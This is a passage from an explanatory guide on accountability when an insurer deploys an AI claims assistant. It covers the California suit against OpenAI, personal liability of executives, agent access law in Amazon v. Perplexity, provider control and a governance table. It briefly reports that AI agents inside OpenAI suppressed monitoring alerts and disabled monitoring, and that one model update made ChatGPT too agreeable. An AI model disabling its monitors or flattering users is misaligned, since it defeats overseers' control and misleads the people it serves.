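Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He calls the company a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers or interferes with the public. He wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of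 poor security practices.

No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the attack.

Some of the state's material comes from those disclosures. Boone notes that Bonta cited an October OpenAI report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A company would be mistaken to conclude that it is safer not to write such things down. The insurer can't fix a fault that nobody records, and ignoring a warning will make it look worse whether the warning was in a report or in an engineer's email.

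### When one person answers

Financial regulators often want a named person to be accountable as well as the company. Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered insurers since December 2018, requires each senior manager to have a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

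The case of TSB, a British bank, shows how this can apply to technology bought from a supplier. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure TSB supervised the supplier properly. He had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them well enough.

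The regime has no separate role for AI. At the insurer, the senior manager in charge of operations, who may be the CISO's boss, would probably be responsible for the assistant's technology. In July 2025 the government and regulators proposed to simplify the regime, mainly by reducing paperwork and advance approvals, while keeping personal accountability.

Each April, New York's financial regulator requires the companies it covers either to certify that they materially complied with its cybersecurity rules in the previous year or to say where they fell short. The CISO and the highest-ranking executive must both sign.

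#### Can a CISO be personally liable for a breach?

Two American cases have worried security chiefs, and neither was simply about failing to stop an attack. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime. Hackers had taken data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers, and the company had paid them $100,000 and made them sign nondisclosure agreements. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

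The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown, in 2023, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. A judge threw out most of the case in 2024, and the commission dropped the rest in November 2025.

For the insurer's CISO, the larger personal danger is therefore probably making a false or incomplete statement about the assistant. Before the CISO tells the board that a handler approves every unusual payment, someone should test whether handlers read what they approve. A signed objection protects a CISO who warned against a launch, but not if they later hide the resulting loss.

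### When an agent enters someone else's system

Suppose a claimant can't find a plumber's invoice and gives the assistant a password for the plumbing firm's customer website. The claimant and the insurer have agreed to let the assistant log in, but the plumbing firm, which owns the website, hasn't.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the leading American case on this problem. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the assistant takes screenshots of what the user sees and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. Only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon.

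Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products weren't authorised to use Amazon's store. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and in March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports the judge's view that Amazon hadn't authorised the access, and that customers' permission for the assistant to use their accounts made no difference.

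The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that order on 4 August. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court held that the assistant is a tool, not a person. It found that the user, rather than Perplexity, accessed Amazon's site, because the user's browser contacted it. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users of AI browsers criminals. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

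On these facts the hacking claim will probably fail, but the ruling concerned a preliminary order and the case continues. The judges said they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They also left open claims under other laws. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman quotes a footnote that leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. He asks what the ruling means for users, who now count as the ones accessing the site.

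Contract claims can be expensive. Ropes & Gray notes that hiQ Labs, which collected public profiles from LinkedIn, won an important appeal under the same hacking law. A lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a message that unauthorised agents violate the conditions its customers have accepted. The next day it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The accusation is unproven, but the August ruling depended on facts about Perplexity's servers, so different facts could change the result.

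The insurer's position is weaker than Perplexity's because the claims assistant runs on the insurer's own servers. If the assistant logged in to the plumbing firm's website, the insurer's machines would contact the site directly, and Ropes & Gray thinks American courts might treat such a design differently. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires consent from someone entitled to control access, and a customer with a password may not be entitled to let in an insurer's software. The insurer can avoid the problem by asking the claimant to download the invoice or by making an agreement with the plumbing firm.

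### What the provider controls

The insurer also depends on its model provider, which can change how the model behaves, restrict how customers use it or stop offering it.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because it made the model agree with people too readily. An insurer's claims assistant with that fault might approve more doubtful claims. Pinning a model version protects the insurer from such changes, but only until the provider retires that version.

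A model provider can also cut off access quickly. In June 2025 Anthropic ended most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models, amid reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, which makes a coding tool. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice.

A provider's financial responsibility is usually small compared with its control over the agent. Standard contracts often cap what the provider owes at the fees paid over the previous twelve months. If the insurer pays the provider £60,000 a year and a faulty update leads to £900,000 in wrong payments, the insurer would recover at most £60,000, and only if it could show that the provider was at fault.

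#### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Department of Defense has taken the argument about provider control much further by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier from its contracts. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

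The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. An army that relies on a model would want to know that the supplier can't change or limit it during an operation.

In August, a federal court in California had ruled the opposite way on a parallel designation made under a different law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On this view, a supplier may say publicly what it won't help with, and a customer who dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere, but the government can't punish the supplier for speaking. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

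The two courts could both be right about the facts. A provider's control can be a real risk to its customers even if the government exaggerated that risk to punish a critic. The same control also benefits customers, because the provider can update a model to make it harder to hijack and can close the account of a fraudster who is using it to write fake claims.

The dispute also matters to ordinary companies because a business that sells to the military may have to stop using a provider the government has excluded, even if the business and the provider both want to continue.

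#### Would an in-house model be safer?

An insurer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has more control and more work:

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model run in-house |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in behaviour | The provider decides, though pinning a version delays them | The model stays the same until the insurer replaces it |
| Limits on use | The provider can change its terms and close the account | The licence sets limits, but the developer can't switch off the copy |
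| Withdrawal | The insurer has to move when the provider retires the model | The copy keeps working, but the developer may stop improving it |
| Newly found weaknesses | The provider can fix them for every customer | The insurer has to find out about them and install a fix or a new model |
| Responsibility to claimants | The insurer | The insurer |

Companies still need to read model licences. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, does not grant companies based in the European Union rights to the versions of the model that can read images.

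For a small insurer, a hosted model is probably the better choice for daily use, because the provider has far more people working on resistance to prompt injection. The insurer can reduce its dependence on the provider by keeping an open-weight model as a backup and testing it on closed claims every few months. If the backup takes over, claims handlers should approve its payments at first, as they should after any significant change of model.

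The Prudential Regulation Authority already expects insurers to have a documented exit plan for any important service they outsource. The need for these plans seems to be growing, as 63% of technology leaders in Deloitte's survey said their reliance on vendors had increased in the past year.

### What the insurer should decide before launch

The insurer should record these decisions before the claims assistant handles its first real email. The entries are examples, and another insurer might reasonably choose differently.

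| Decision | The insurer's entry | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| May the assistant pay claims, and how much loss is acceptable? | Yes, up to 500 pounds a claim; stop and review if wrong payments exceed 3,000 pounds in a month | Head of claims |
| Which security tests must it pass? | Injection tests by people who can adapt their attacks, and fake requests to check the handlers | CISO |
| Which files and accounts can it reach? | One household claim at a time, with no access to motor files | Head of IT |
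| Which data may go to the provider? | Property claims only, with bank details removed | Chief data officer, with the data protection officer's advice |
| What may it promise claimants? | Nothing beyond the standard letters; the insurer honours any mistake a claimant has relied on | General counsel |
| How does a claimant reach a person? | Every letter gives a phone number, and a handler reviews any disputed decision | Head of complaints |
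| May it log in to other companies' systems? | Only with the system owner's written agreement | General counsel |
| Who can stop it, and who can restart it? | The duty manager or the CISO can stop it at any hour; restarting needs the CISO and the head of claims | CISO |
| When may the model change? | After the new version has handled last year's closed claims correctly in a trial | Head of IT |
| What happens if the provider withdraws it? | Handlers take over the same day, and the substitute model starts under their supervision | Chief operating officer |
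| Who reports a serious incident? | The chief risk officer tells the regulators, within 72 hours if a personal data breach requires it | Chief risk officer |
| Which senior manager answers to the financial regulator? | The chief operating officer, in the written statement of responsibilities | Chief executive |

The data protection officer advises on the fourth decision but does not make it, because British law requires the officer to be independent, and someone monitoring their own choices would find that difficult.

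In the real record, the insurer should put a person's name beside each job title, along with a deputy and a review date. If nobody will accept responsibility for one of these decisions, the insurer can launch the agent without the power that decision covers. For example, handlers could approve every payment until someone accepts responsibility for the 500-pound limit.
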